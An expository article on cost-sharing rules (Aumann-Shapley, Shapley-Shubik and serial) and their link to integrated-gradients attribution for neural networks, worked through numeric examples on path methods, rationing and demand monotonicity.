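# Serial Cost Sharing and the Aumann-Shapley Rule: Two Paths for Dividing a Cost or Explaining a Prediction

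## What is a cost-sharing rule, and how can it explain a prediction?

Cost sharing is the problem of dividing a joint bill among the people who incurred it. For example, when several towns draw water from one network, the total cost can be higher or lower than the sum of what it would cost to serve each town alone, so it isn't obvious what each town owes. Economists have worked on formulas for this since Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper on cooperative games. In 2017, machine learning researchers began using one of these formulas to divide a neural network's output among its input features.

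The general problem has agents 1 to n. Agent i asks for a quantity qᵢ of her own good, and this quantity is her demand. A cost function C gives the cost C(z) of every bundle of goods z, including bundles that nobody ordered. An empty order costs nothing, so C(0) = 0, and C never falls when a demand rises. A cost-sharing rule is a formula that turns C and the list of demands q into shares y₁, …, yₙ, none of them negative, with

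y₁ + … + yₙ = C(q).

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) gives an example that shows why dividing a cost is difficult. Two agents, here called Ann and Bo, demand 5 units and 1 unit, and the cost is the cube of the total, so the bill is 6³ = 216. The first unit supplied costs 1, the second costs 7, and the next four cost 19, 37, 61 and 91. Bo demanded only one unit, and it is unclear whether he should be charged for a cheap one or an expensive one.

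### Additivity and the dummy axiom

Additivity requires that each person's share of the sum of two cost functions equal the sum of their shares of each function. If the water bill has two parts, pipes and pumping, the accountant gets the same result by dividing the parts separately or the whole bill at once. Moulin and Vohra (2003), in *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods*, call additivity the key to most of the axiomatic results in the field.

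The dummy axiom requires that an agent whose demand never affects the cost pay nothing. Moulin and Vohra read it as a ban on cross-subsidy, meaning that nobody should pay for costs she did not cause. Accepting the axiom means deciding that differences in cost should affect the shares, and people often prefer the opposite principle. Post offices, for example, charge the same for a rural letter as for an urban one, although the two cost different amounts to deliver. Dividing the bill in proportion to the quantities demanded also ignores such differences. This rule is additive but fails the dummy axiom, because someone who orders ten units of a good that costs nothing to produce still pays for them.

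### Path methods

Marginal cost, the partial derivative ∂ᵢC, is the natural measure of what an agent causes, but charging everyone the marginal cost at the final bundle collects the wrong amount. In the cubic example, that price is 3 × 6² = 108 per unit, so six units would bring in 648, three times the total cost.

The remedy is to charge marginal costs while the demands build up. Choose a path γ(t) that starts at γ(0) = 0, ends at γ(1) = q, and never lets any quantity fall on the way. At time t agent i's quantity grows at speed γᵢ′(t), and each extra bit of it adds ∂ᵢC(γ(t)) to the cost per unit. Agent i pays for her own additions and for nobody else's:

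yᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢC(γ(t)) γᵢ′(t) dt.

This is a path method. The shares add up to the bill by the gradient theorem, which is the fundamental theorem of calculus applied along a curve. By the chain rule, the cost of the growing bundle rises at the rate

d/dt C(γ(t)) = ∂₁C(γ(t)) γ₁′(t) + … + ∂ₙC(γ(t)) γₙ′(t),

and the right-hand side is exactly what the agents together are paying at time t. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives total payments of C(q) − C(0), which is C(q). The path makes no difference to this total, only to its division.

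Sun and Sundararajan (2011) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* that the axioms follow just as quickly. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, which gives additivity. If agent i's demand never affects the cost, then ∂ᵢC is zero everywhere, and so is her share. Marginal costs and speeds are never negative, so the shares can't be negative.

The converse is much less obvious. Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, proved that when cost functions are smooth and non-decreasing and shares are non-negative, every method that satisfies additivity and the dummy axiom is an average of path methods whose paths never decrease any quantity. Friedman noted in an earlier working paper that the average may include infinitely many paths. The paths may depend on the demands but not on the cost function.

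The case where goods come in whole units, which Moulin and Vohra treat, gives some intuition for this. There, any non-decreasing cost function is a weighted sum of all-or-nothing functions, which cost 0 until the bundle is large enough and 1 from then on. By additivity, the shares for these simple functions determine the entire rule. Moulin and Vohra show that such a rule amounts to sending one unit of flow through the grid of bundles from 0 to q, and any such flow is a mixture of single routes. By the dummy axiom, the agent whose quantity goes up at each step of a route pays the increase in cost at that step.

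In whole units, the cubic example has six paths, because Bo's unit can come anywhere from first to sixth. His share is 1, 7, 19, 37, 61 or 91, depending on that position, and an average of paths can give him any share from 1 to 91. The two axioms therefore reduce the problem to a choice of path, but they don't determine Bo's share. That requires further axioms or some other reason to favour a path.

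### The diagonal and the edges

The Aumann-Shapley rule is the path method on the diagonal, γ(t) = tq, where all demands grow in proportion and finish together. The speed of good i along this path is constantly qᵢ, so the general formula becomes

yᵢ = qᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢC(tq) dt.

The integral is the unit price of good i, equal to its marginal cost averaged over all scales of production from zero to the full order. When cost depends only on the sum of the demands, all goods have the same marginal cost at any given point, so the price equals the average cost. Ann and Bo each pay 216/6 = 36 per unit, for a total of 180 for Ann and 36 for Bo.

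Haimanko (2001), in *Cost sharing*, traces how the rule entered economics. Robert Aumann and Shapley developed the underlying theory in 1974 for games with a continuum of players, each too small to matter alone. Billera and colleagues used the rule in 1978 to set telephone rates, and in 1982 two pairs of economists justified it using only costs and prices.

The Shapley-Shubik rule raises the demands one at a time. For a given order of the agents, it raises the first agent's demand from zero to its full amount, then the second's, and so on, and charges each agent the extra cost of adding her demand. Each order gives a path along the edges of the box between 0 and q, and the rule averages the charges over all n! orders. Bo pays 1 if he goes first and 91 if he goes last, so his share is 46 and Ann's is 170.

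Sundararajan and Najmi connect the Shapley-Shubik and Aumann-Shapley rules by cutting every demand into many small pieces and treating each piece as a separate agent. Each random order of the pieces then traces a staircase through the box. As the pieces shrink, the staircases get closer to the diagonal, so for a smooth function the Shapley-Shubik shares approach the Aumann-Shapley shares. In the cubic example, single units are already small enough for the shares to match. Bo's unit is equally likely to take any of the six places, so Bo's share is the average of 1, 7, 19, 37, 61 and 91, which is 36, the same as under the Aumann-Shapley rule.

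Sun and Sundararajan showed that the two rules agree without any cutting exactly when the function is a sum of two parts. In the first, each variable appears only to the first power, as in q₁q₂. The second is a sum of functions of one variable each. A term such as q₁²q₂, which the cube contains, is enough to make the rules differ.

A path can also be seen as a way of rationing, since it determines who gets the units made so far when only part of the full order has been produced. Moulin (2002), in *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing*, shows that additive rules correspond one for one to ways of rationing a single good among people with different claims. Rationing in proportion to claims gives Aumann-Shapley, and serving people in random order gives Shapley-Shubik. Giving everyone the same amount, up to their claim, gives the serial rule, whose path sets demand i to min(t, qᵢ) at time t. Friedman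 and Moulin, in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, compare all three rules when the goods differ. All three satisfy additivity and the dummy axiom.

### From costs to predictions

Let F be a model that turns a list of features x into a number, such as the score an image classifier gives to the label "fireboat". Explaining the score means saying how much each feature contributed to it relative to a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features. For images, the baseline is often all black.

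The translation takes one line. Features replace agents, the change xᵢ − x′ᵢ replaces the demand qᵢ, and the change in output replaces the cost:

C(z) = F(x′ + z) − F(x′).

Then C(0) = 0 automatically, and C(q) is the difference between the prediction and the model's output at the baseline. Putting this C into the Aumann-Shapley formula gives

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢF(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced this method as integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and noted that it corresponds to Aumann-Shapley. The two formulas are the same up to a shift of the starting point. The gradient theorem again implies that the shares add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property the machine-learning papers call completeness.

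Some recent work uses "Aumann-Shapley" more loosely. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) applies the name to the integral along any fixed path and reserves "integrated gradients" for the straight path. In the cost-sharing literature, "Aumann-Shapley" refers only to the integral along the diagonal.

Sun and Sundararajan give an example that doesn't involve a neural network. A firm's spending on an imported good is the amount bought times the foreign price times the exchange rate. Between two quarters, the amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the partial derivative at the end point assigns 18, 82.5 and 30 to the amount, price and exchange rate respectively, for a total of 130.5. The straight-line integral assigns about 8.6 to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to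 the exchange rate, which add up to 86.

The same translation applies to the Shapley-Shubik rule. Sundararajan and colleagues preferred the diagonal partly because it requires less computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so a single path along the edges takes 10,000 calls to the network, and there are 10,000! such paths to average. Integrated gradients, which follows the diagonal, takes 20 to 300 calls.

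They were more hesitant about which answer is right. If the output is the smaller of two features, which go from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3, the diagonal credits the first feature with everything, since it is the smaller one all the way along. Shapley-Shubik gives each feature one half, because the output stays at 0 until both have moved. Choosing between these results seemed to them "somewhat subjective". (Sundararajan and Najmi later print shares of 2.5 and −1.5 for a similar case, with an input of 5 and 1. That looks like a slip, as the definition again gives one half each.)

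Kinks of this sort can also leave the diagonal formula undefined. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) give the example of a function that returns the larger of two features, both of which go from 0 to 1. The straight line runs along the kink, so the partial derivatives do not exist anywhere on it. Haimanko had already addressed the same problem for cost functions by averaging derivatives taken in random directions off the diagonal, which would give each feature one half in this example.

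### Where the translation strains

A model's output can fall when a feature increases. Negative shares make sense in an explanation, where a feature may have counted against the prediction, though they make no sense on a bill. But Friedman's theorem assumes non-decreasing functions and non-negative shares. Sundararajan and colleagues had cited it to claim that only path methods satisfy their axioms. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that this claim is false for models if the paths have to be monotone, as Friedman's are.

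They object that a path that doubles back also satisfies the axioms. Take F = x₁x₂, with both features going from 0 to 1, and a path that travels once around the unit square before finishing: from (0,0) to (1,0), (1,1), (0,1), back to (0,0), then to (1,0) and (1,1) again. The second feature rises twice while the first is at 1, so its share is 2. The first feature falls once while the second is at 1, so its share is −1. The shares add up to 1 as they should, but the first feature gets a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output.

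Lundstrom and colleagues repair the theorem by adding an axiom that no share is negative if the output never falls along any monotone path from baseline to input. Averages of monotone path methods are then again the only methods that satisfy the axioms for smooth (strictly, analytic) models, and the result extends to networks with kinks wherever the shares exist.

Sundararajan and Najmi had used a different method, which turns any explanation problem into two cost-sharing problems. They shift the baseline to zero, flip the sign of any feature that decreased, and add a linear function steep enough that the output never falls as a feature increases. By linearity, the shares for the original model are the shares for the resulting sum minus those for the linear function. Lundstrom and colleagues reject the uniqueness results that Sundararajan and Najmi drew from this, for the same reason as before.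 The construction still computes shares correctly for the diagonal path. Because it shifts and flips features but never rescales them, it does not obviously depend on the rule giving the same shares in any units.

The other difference is that features, such as pixels, do not choose their values. An agent who dislikes her share can ask for less next time, and much of the economic argument over cost-sharing rules is about how agents respond to their shares. Sometimes, though, people do control a feature's value. In the import example, the procurement department negotiates the price, and Sun and Sundararajan suggest that the shares could be used to set its bonus.

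## How does the serial rule divide a cost?

The serial rule began as a way to run a network switch. Scott Shenker, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, introduced it in 1990 under the name Fair Share. *Making Greed Work in Networks* describes several users who send packets through one switch, where the packets have to queue. A user's cost is the average number of her packets in the queue. If the switch can process one packet per second on average, and packets arrive at a total rate of x per second, the average queue is x/(1 − x) packets long, whatever order the switch serves them in. The operator can't shorten the total queue by changing the order, but can decide whose packets wait.

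Suppose three users send 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 packets per second. The total rate is 0.6, so the queue averages 1.5 packets. If the switch serves packets in order of arrival, each user's part of the queue is proportional to her rate, so the three parts are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. This amounts to charging everyone the average cost, as the Aumann-Shapley rule does for a single good.

Fair Share uses priority classes instead. All three users send packets in the top class at a rate of 0.1, which is everything the lightest user sends. The two heavier users each send another 0.1 in the second class, and the heaviest user sends her last 0.1 in the third. The switch always serves a higher class first, so packets in the top class wait only for each other. Their total rate is 0.3 and their queue is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43 packets, a third of which belongs to each user. The top two classes together have a rate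 of 0.5 and a queue of 1, so the second class adds 0.57, split equally between the two heavier users. The third class adds the remaining 0.5, which belongs entirely to the heaviest user. The three users' queues are about 0.14, 0.43 and 0.93 packets.

Two years later, in *Serial Cost Sharing*, Moulin and Shenker (1992) turned this into a general rule for dividing costs, gave it its present name, and showed that it has unusually good incentive properties.

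### A single good

Suppose that cost depends only on the total quantity Q, and number the agents so that q₁ ≤ q₂ ≤ … ≤ qₙ. The rule proceeds in stages. In the first, everyone receives q₁, and all n agents split the cost equally. Agent 1 then has what she asked for and leaves. In the second, the others go up to q₂ and split the added cost among the n − 1 of them, and so on until only agent n remains. At the end of stage k the total quantity is

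sₖ = q₁ + … + qₖ₋₁ + (n − k + 1)qₖ,

because agents 1 to k − 1 have their full demands and everyone else has qₖ. The shares are therefore

y₁ = C(s₁)/n,

yₖ = yₖ₋₁ + (C(sₖ) − C(sₖ₋₁))/(n − k + 1).

For example, let the cost be C(Q) = Q² and the demands 1, 2 and 3.

| Stage | Agents still growing | Total quantity at the end | Cost so far | Added cost | Payment by each growing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
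| 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 5 | 25 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 36 | 11 | 11 |

Agent 1 pays 3, agent 2 pays 3 + 8 = 11, and agent 3 pays 3 + 8 + 11 = 22. Under the Aumann-Shapley rule, each agent pays the average cost of 36/6 = 6 per unit, so their payments are 6, 12 and 18.

If agent 3 asks for 4 units instead of 3, the total cost rises from 36 to 49. The first two stages don't change, and the third now costs 49 − 25 = 24, so the serial shares are 3, 11 and 35. Agent 3 pays the whole increase of 13. Under the Aumann-Shapley rule, the price rises to 7 per unit and the shares become 7, 14 and 28. Agents 1 and 2 now pay 3 more between them, although neither has ordered more.

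In the cubic example, Ann wanted 5 units and Bo wanted 1. The serial rule splits the cost of the first two units, 1 + 7 = 8, equally between them, so Bo pays 4 and Ann pays the remaining 212. Bo pays much less than he did under the Aumann-Shapley rule, which charged him 36, or the Shapley-Shubik rule, which charged him 46.

But the serial rule favors small demanders only when marginal costs rise, the case Moulin and Shenker studied. Suppose the first three units cost 10 each and all later ones cost 1 each. With demands of 1, 2 and 3, the total cost is 33. The serial shares are 10, 11 and 12, while average cost gives 5.5, 11 and 16.5. Agent 1 pays nearly twice as much under the serial rule because her share is based only on the expensive early units, so she gets none of the benefit when larger orders bring down the average cost.

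### Different goods

When the goods differ, splitting the added cost equally is hard to justify. If agent 1 wants gravel and agent 2 wants gold, they shouldn't pay the same for the first kilogram of each. Friedman and Moulin keep the idea that everyone's quantity grows at the same speed, but charge each agent the marginal costs of her own good. At time t, demand i stands at min(t, qᵢ), so the path is

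γ(t) = (min(t, q₁), …, min(t, qₙ)).

Agent i's quantity grows at speed 1 until time qᵢ and at speed 0 after that, so the general formula for a path method becomes

yᵢ = ∫₀^qᵢ ∂ᵢC(min(t, q₁), …, min(t, qₙ)) dt.

Time now runs from 0 to the largest demand, rather than from 0 to 1 as in the earlier formula. This doesn't change the shares, which depend on the route and not on how fast the bundle travels along it. *Multi-Service Serial Cost Sharing* (Koster, 1998) describes the same route as a series of straight lines from 0 to (q₁, q₁, …, q₁), then to (q₁, q₂, …, q₂), and so on to q.

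Under the serial rule, all the demands start rising at once and the smallest stops first, so only the finishing times come in series. The word "serial" can suggest that the rule fills agent 1's order before it starts on agent 2's, but that would be a path along the edges of the box, like those that the Shapley-Shubik rule averages. With C(Q) = Q² and demands of 1, 2 and 3, serving the agents in that order would cost them 1, 8 and 27.

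For a single good, the integral gives back the formula with stages. All the partial derivatives then equal C′(S(t)), where S(t) is the total quantity at time t. Between times qₖ₋₁ and qₖ there are n − k + 1 agents still growing, so S(t) rises at speed n − k + 1, from sₖ₋₁ to sₖ. Changing the variable from t to S, each of these agents pays

∫ C′(S(t)) dt = (C(sₖ) − C(sₖ₋₁))/(n − k + 1)

in this stage, which is an equal split of the added cost.

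One could also apply the formula with stages directly to different goods, evaluating C at the corners of the path and splitting each increase equally. *Serial Cost Sharing in Multidimensional Contexts* (Téjédo and Truchon, 2001) calls this the Direct Serial Rule and credits it to the economist Yves Sprumont. It uses the same corners as Friedman and Moulin's rule but can give very different shares. If the cost is q₁ + 5q₂ and each agent wants one unit, the Direct Serial Rule charges each agent 3, while Friedman and Moulin's rule charges them 1 and 5. If good 1 were free, the Direct Serial Rule would still charge agent 1 half the cost, which violates the dummy axiom.

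The two rules agree when the cost function is symmetric, meaning the cost doesn't change if any two agents swap quantities. Agents whose quantities are still growing always have equal quantities, so symmetry makes their marginal costs equal too.

### A window of width 1 and height 3

The product C = q₁q₂ is a useful test case because one can draw it. Suppose agent 1 chooses the width q₁ of a window, agent 2 chooses its height q₂, and glass costs 1 per square metre. If the width is 1 metre and the height is 3 metres, the bill is 3. The marginal cost of each dimension is the current length of the other.

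On the serial path, the window first grows as a square. At time 1 it measures 1 by 1, and each agent has paid ∫₀¹ t dt = 0.5. Agent 1 now has the width she wants, so only the height keeps growing, from 1 to 3. This costs 1 per metre and agent 2 pays all of it, so agent 1's share is 0.5 and agent 2's is 2.5.

On the diagonal, the window keeps its final proportions throughout and is always three times as high as it is wide. If the height grows by 1 metre per unit of time, as it does on the serial path, the width grows by a third of a metre, and both agents finish at time 3.

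| Time | Serial path (width, height) | Paid by agent 1 | Paid by agent 2 | Diagonal (width, height) | Paid by each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | (1/3, 1) | 1/6 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 0.5 | 1.5 | (2/3, 2) | 2/3 |
| 3 | (1, 3) | 0.5 | 2.5 | (1, 3) | 1.5 |

The Aumann-Shapley shares are therefore 1.5 each. The Shapley-Shubik rule gives the same shares by averaging over the two orders in which the dimensions can be added. If agent 1's width is added first, it costs nothing because the window has no height yet, and agent 2 then pays the whole 3. If agent 2's height is added first, agent 1 pays the whole 3. Each agent pays 1.5 on average.

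Each path can be drawn on the window from the bottom left corner to the top right. Agent 1 pays the current height for every bit of width she adds, so her share is the area below the path, and agent 2's share is the area above it. The diagonal cuts the window in half. The serial path leaves the corner at 45 degrees, reaches the right-hand edge at a height of 1 and then follows the edge up, so the region below it is a triangle with an area of 0.5.

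Aumann-Shapley and Shapley-Shubik both charge each agent 1.5, and there is a good case for this split, since there would be no glass to pay for if either dimension were zero. The serial rule instead starts from the smaller demand. If agent 2 had asked for as little as agent 1, the window would have been one square metre and they would have split its cost equally. Agent 2 asked for more, so agent 2 pays the extra cost.

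The serial rule requires comparing the sizes of demands, which is easy for a width and a height that are both in metres. It is less clear whether someone who wants 3 kilowatt-hours of electricity is asking for more than someone who wants 1 cubic metre of water. The serial shares therefore depend on the choice of units. The Moulin-Shenker rule fixes this defect by letting the path depend on the cost function.

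### Independence of larger demands

In the window example, agent 1 would have paid 0.5 for any height from 1 metre up. More generally, an agent's share never depends on how far larger demands exceed her own. Agent i's payments stop at time qᵢ. If agent j's demand is at least qᵢ, then min(t, qⱼ) = t at every moment up to qᵢ, so qⱼ does not appear in the formula for yᵢ.

Smaller demands do matter. If qⱼ is less than qᵢ, then from time qⱼ onwards agent i pays marginal costs at bundles that contain exactly qⱼ of good j. The dependence therefore runs in one direction, from small demands to large ones. Mosk-Aoyama and Roughgarden, in *Worst-Case Efficiency Analysis of Queueing Disciplines*, show this pattern for the cost Q² by calculating how fast each agent's share rises as she asks for more. With three agents, the rates under the two rules are:

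| Agent | Serial rule | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6q₁ | 2q₁ + q₂ + q₃ |
| 2 | 2q₁ + 4q₂ | q₁ + 2q₂ + q₃ |
| 3 | 2q₁ + 2q₂ + 2q₃ | q₁ + q₂ + 2q₃ |

In the serial column each agent's rate contains only her own demand and the smaller ones. Under average cost, every demand affects everyone.

For a single good, Téjédo and Truchon note that the serial rule is the only one that combines this independence with equal treatment of equals, the requirement that agents with equal demands pay equal shares. We can see why by building up the example from equal demands. If all three agents want 1 unit, the bill is 9 and each must pay 3. If agents 2 and 3 then raise their demands to 2 units each, the bill is 25. Agent 1 must still pay 3, and the other two, whose demands are equal, must pay 11 each. If agent 3 then raises its demand to 3, the bill is 36, the first two shares must stay at 3 and 11,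 and agent 3 must pay the remaining 22. The two requirements determine every share, and the argument doesn't use additivity.

When marginal costs rise, independence also puts a ceiling on each share. Agent i pays the most when everyone else asks for at least as much as she does, and her share is then C(nqᵢ)/n. Shenker calls a rule with this guarantee protective. In the example, the ceilings are 3, 12 and 27, and the actual shares are 3, 11 and 22. The average cost rule has no such ceiling. If agent 3 asked for 97 units instead of 3, the price would be 100 per unit and agent 1 would owe 100 for her single unit, whereas under the serial rule she would still owe 3.

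When the goods differ, the guarantee is weaker than it sounds because "larger" refers to the quantities demanded, not their costs. Koster considers a stricter requirement, the serial principle, under which a further increase in agent j's demand must not change agent i's share if j already pays at least as much as i. Friedman and Moulin's rule does not satisfy this principle.

An agent's share can rise when another agent who already pays more increases their demand. Suppose the cost is q₁ + 10q₂ + q₁q₂, and agents 1 and 2 demand 2 units and 1 unit, respectively. Agent 1 pays 3.5 and agent 2 pays 10.5, three times as much. If agent 2 then demands 2 units, agent 1's share rises to 4. The rule doesn't protect agent 1 from this increase because agent 2 initially demanded the smaller quantity.

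### Two ways to ration

For a single good, Moulin's link between additive rules and rationing takes the form of an integral. If only S units are available, fewer than the agents want in total, let rᵢ(S) be the amount that agent i gets. Her cost share is then

yᵢ = ∫₀^Q C′(S) rᵢ′(S) dS.

The agents split the cost of each small additional quantity in the same proportions as the rationing method would divide that quantity among them. If an extra unit would go half to agent 2 and half to agent 3, they each pay half of its cost.

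Under proportional rationing, which gives the diagonal path, rᵢ(S) = qᵢS/Q. So rᵢ′(S) is always qᵢ/Q, and the integral is qᵢC(Q)/Q, the average cost times qᵢ.

The serial rule comes from equal gains, which Moulin calls uniform rationing. Under this method, rᵢ(S) = min(t, qᵢ), with t chosen so that the amounts add up to S. These amounts are the quantities on the serial path at time t.

If the demands are 1, 2 and 3 but only 3 units are available, equal gains gives each agent 1 unit, while proportional rationing gives them 0.5, 1 and 1.5. With 5 units, equal gains gives 1, 2 and 2, while proportional rationing gives about 0.83, 1.67 and 2.5. As the supply grows from 3 to 5 units, equal gains splits every extra unit equally between agents 2 and 3. This is why, when the cost is Q², they each pay half of the increase from 9 to 25.

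Equal gains is much older than the serial rule. In the twelfth century, Maimonides prescribed it for a debtor who can't repay everyone, and his example happens to have the same proportions. Three creditors are owed 100, 200 and 300. If the debtor has 500, each creditor first receives 100, and the one owed 100 withdraws. The other two divide the remaining 200 equally, so the creditors end up with 100, 200 and 200.

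The correspondence gives another way to argue about the choice of path, since people may have firmer views about shortages than about marginal costs. But priority that helps an agent in a shortage may not help her in cost sharing. In a shortage, equal gains favours the agent with the smallest claim, who is the first to receive everything she asked for. In cost sharing, the same priority means that she pays for the early units, which helps her if they cost less than later ones and hurts her if they cost more.

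## What happens to a share when its demand grows?

When one agent raises her demand and the others keep theirs, the total cost can't fall. Demand monotonicity requires that her own share not fall either. The axiom doesn't restrict the other agents' shares, which may also rise, as Truchon and Téjédo (2002) point out in *Monotonicity and Bounds for Cost Shares under the Path Serial Rule*.

One reason to want this is fairness. An agent who takes more from a shared facility either raises its cost or leaves it unchanged, so it would be odd to lower her bill. The comparison is between two possible bills for the same agent, so it makes sense even when agents demand different goods, such as gravel and gold.

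The other reason to require demand monotonicity is that it protects against inflated demands. Whoever divides the cost usually sees what people order but not what they need. If a larger order lowers an agent's share, the agent can save money by ordering too much and throwing away the surplus, and the facility then produces goods that nobody uses. Demand monotonicity removes this incentive, but not the incentive to order too little, which depends on how much the goods are worth to the agent.

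The Aumann-Shapley rule satisfies the axiom for a single good but can violate it when the goods differ. With a single good, agent i pays the total cost C(Q) times her fraction qᵢ/Q of the order, and neither factor falls when qᵢ rises.

### A larger order and a smaller bill

Take the cost function C = q₁q₂/(q₁ + q₂). The cost rises with both demands but always stays below the smaller one. The marginal costs are

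∂₁C = q₂²/(q₁ + q₂)² and ∂₂C = q₁²/(q₁ + q₂)².

The marginal costs depend only on the ratio of the two quantities, which doesn't change along the diagonal, so the Aumann-Shapley price of good 1 is its marginal cost at the final bundle. If agent 2 demands 1 unit, agent 1's share is q₁/(1 + q₁)².

Now let agent 1 raise her demand from 1 to 3. The total cost goes from 0.5 to 0.75, and the shares change as follows:

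| Rule | Agent 1, before | Agent 1, after | Agent 2, before | Agent 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann-Shapley | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.5625 |
| Serial | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shapley-Shubik | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

Under the Aumann-Shapley rule, the price of good 1 falls from 0.25 to 0.0625 per unit. Agent 1 buys three times as much at a quarter of the price, so she pays 0.0625 less in total, while agent 2 pays 0.3125 more for the same demand as before. Agent 1's payment keeps falling as her demand grows. If she asked for 99 units, the total cost would be 0.99, and she would pay only about 0.01.

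Under the serial rule, each agent pays 0.25 while both quantities grow to 1. Agent 1 then continues alone from 1 to 3 and pays

∫₁³ 1/(1 + x)² dx = 1/2 − 1/4 = 0.25

for the extra two units. The Shapley-Shubik rule splits the bill equally in both cases, because the cost is zero if either agent is absent.

This cost function isn't smooth at the origin, because ∂₁C can tend to any value between 0 and 1 depending on the direction from which a bundle approaches zero. The shares are still well defined, since the marginal costs are bounded and a single point on the path adds nothing to the integral. Theorems such as Friedman's assume smooth cost functions, but an Aumann-Shapley share can also drop under those. Adding 0.01 to the denominator makes the function smooth at every bundle, and the cost still never falls when a demand grows, yet agent 1's share drops from about 0.249 to 0.192.

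### Tilting a path and extending it

Agent 1's larger order changes what she pays for every unit, including the first. With demands of 1 and 1, the diagonal passes through bundles with equal amounts of both goods. With demands of 3 and 1, it tilts towards agent 1's axis, so agent 2 has only a third of a unit when agent 1 has one. Good 1 has a low marginal cost when there is little of good 2, so agent 1's early units become cheaper too.

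The serial path from (0,0) to (1,1) does not change. Agent 1's larger order only adds a segment from (1,1) to (3,1), and she pays for that segment on top of her old share.

Differentiating agent 1's Aumann-Shapley share shows when the tilt can do harm:

dy₁/dq₁ = ∫₀¹ ∂₁C(tq) dt + q₁ ∫₀¹ t ∂₁₁C(tq) dt.

The integral before the plus sign is the price of one more unit, which is never negative. The term after it is the change in what she pays for the units she had already ordered. ∂₁₁C is the rate at which good 1's marginal cost changes as its own quantity grows, so her share can fall only if that marginal cost falls somewhere on the diagonal. In the window example, each extra metre of width costs the same as the last, so her share cannot fall. The Aumann-Shapley share is q₁q₂/2, which rises with both demands.

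Economies of scale also prevent an agent's share from falling when its demand grows. Boyer, Moreaux and Truchon (2002), in *Partage des coûts et tarification des infrastructures*, define them as costs where any given addition becomes cheaper as the demands grow. A larger order by agent 1 then lowers the marginal costs of the other goods, so nobody else pays more, and since the total cost hasn't fallen, agent 1 can't pay less. Without economies of scale, Boyer and colleagues find no such guarantee.

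Together, the two conditions mean that a failure can occur only if more of good 1 makes further units of good 1 cheaper and, at least somewhere, makes another good more expensive. This can happen when two goods work together and the scarcer one determines most of the cost. Such situations aren't unusual, so the counterexample is hard to dismiss as a curiosity.

The serial rule satisfies demand monotonicity for every cost function C that never falls when a demand rises. Agent i's share is the integral of ∂ᵢC along the serial path from time 0 to time qᵢ. Her own quantity at each time t up to time qᵢ is t, so qᵢ appears only as the upper limit of the integral. If she raises her demand to qᵢ′, she pays the same amount as before plus the integral of ∂ᵢC from qᵢ to qᵢ′. This addition can't be negative, because C never falls when good i increases.

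The argument holds without assuming that marginal costs rise or fall, or that the cost rises with the other demands. If a larger demand by agent 2 made the whole project cheaper, agent 2's share could be negative, but agent 1 still couldn't save money by asking for more.

The Shapley-Shubik rule satisfies demand monotonicity for a similar reason. In each order, an agent pays the cost of serving her and everyone ahead of her, minus the cost of serving only those ahead. Raising her demand cannot lower the first cost and does not change the second, so her payment cannot fall. Of the three rules, only Aumann-Shapley violates demand monotonicity, which Friedman and Moulin use as an axiom in characterizing the serial rule.

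A serial rule that scales demands in proportion can lower an agent's share when her demand grows. The Path Serial Rule of Truchon and Téjédo, designed for agents who each want several goods, ranks the agents by the cost of serving each one alone, then shrinks the larger orders until they are comparable with the smaller ones. In the radial version, every item in an order shrinks by the same factor. An agent who raises only one item changes the proportions of her order and of its shrunken versions, so her share can fall. The change tilts the line along which her order shrinks, just as raising one agent's demand tilts the diagonal in the Aumann-Shapley rule. If she raises all the items by the same factor, her order stays on the same line and she never pays less.

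### When several agents ask for more

Group demand monotonicity extends demand monotonicity to agents who act together. If several agents ask for more at once, at least one of them must pay no less than before. A group can consist of one agent, so any rule that fails demand monotonicity, including Aumann-Shapley, fails this too. If the group includes everyone, the condition holds automatically because the total cost doesn't fall. The condition therefore adds something new only when there are at least three agents, for example when two raise their demands and the third keeps its demand unchanged.

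For example, suppose a warehouse charges 1 per day for each pallet it stores, up to a maximum of 2 per day. Agents 1 and 2 choose how many pallets to store, and agent 3 chooses how many days to store them. The cost is

C = q₃ × min(q₁ + q₂, 2).

With one pallet each and one day, the bill is 2. If agents 1 and 2 each store a second pallet, they have already reached the maximum, so the bill is still 2. The shares of agents 1, 2 and 3 are:

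| Rule | One pallet each | Two pallets each |
|---|---|---|
| Serial | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 |
| Shapley-Shubik | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 1.33 |
| Aumann-Shapley | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 1.5 |

Under the Shapley-Shubik rule, both agents can pay less by asking for more. The rule still satisfies demand monotonicity, because that property only restricts how an agent's demand affects her own share. When agent 1 first goes from one pallet to two, her share rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and agent 2's falls from 1/2 to 1/6. When agent 2 then does the same, his share rises from 1/6 to 1/3 and agent 1's falls from 2/3 to 1/3. Each extra pallet costs its owner 1/6 and saves the other agent 1/3.

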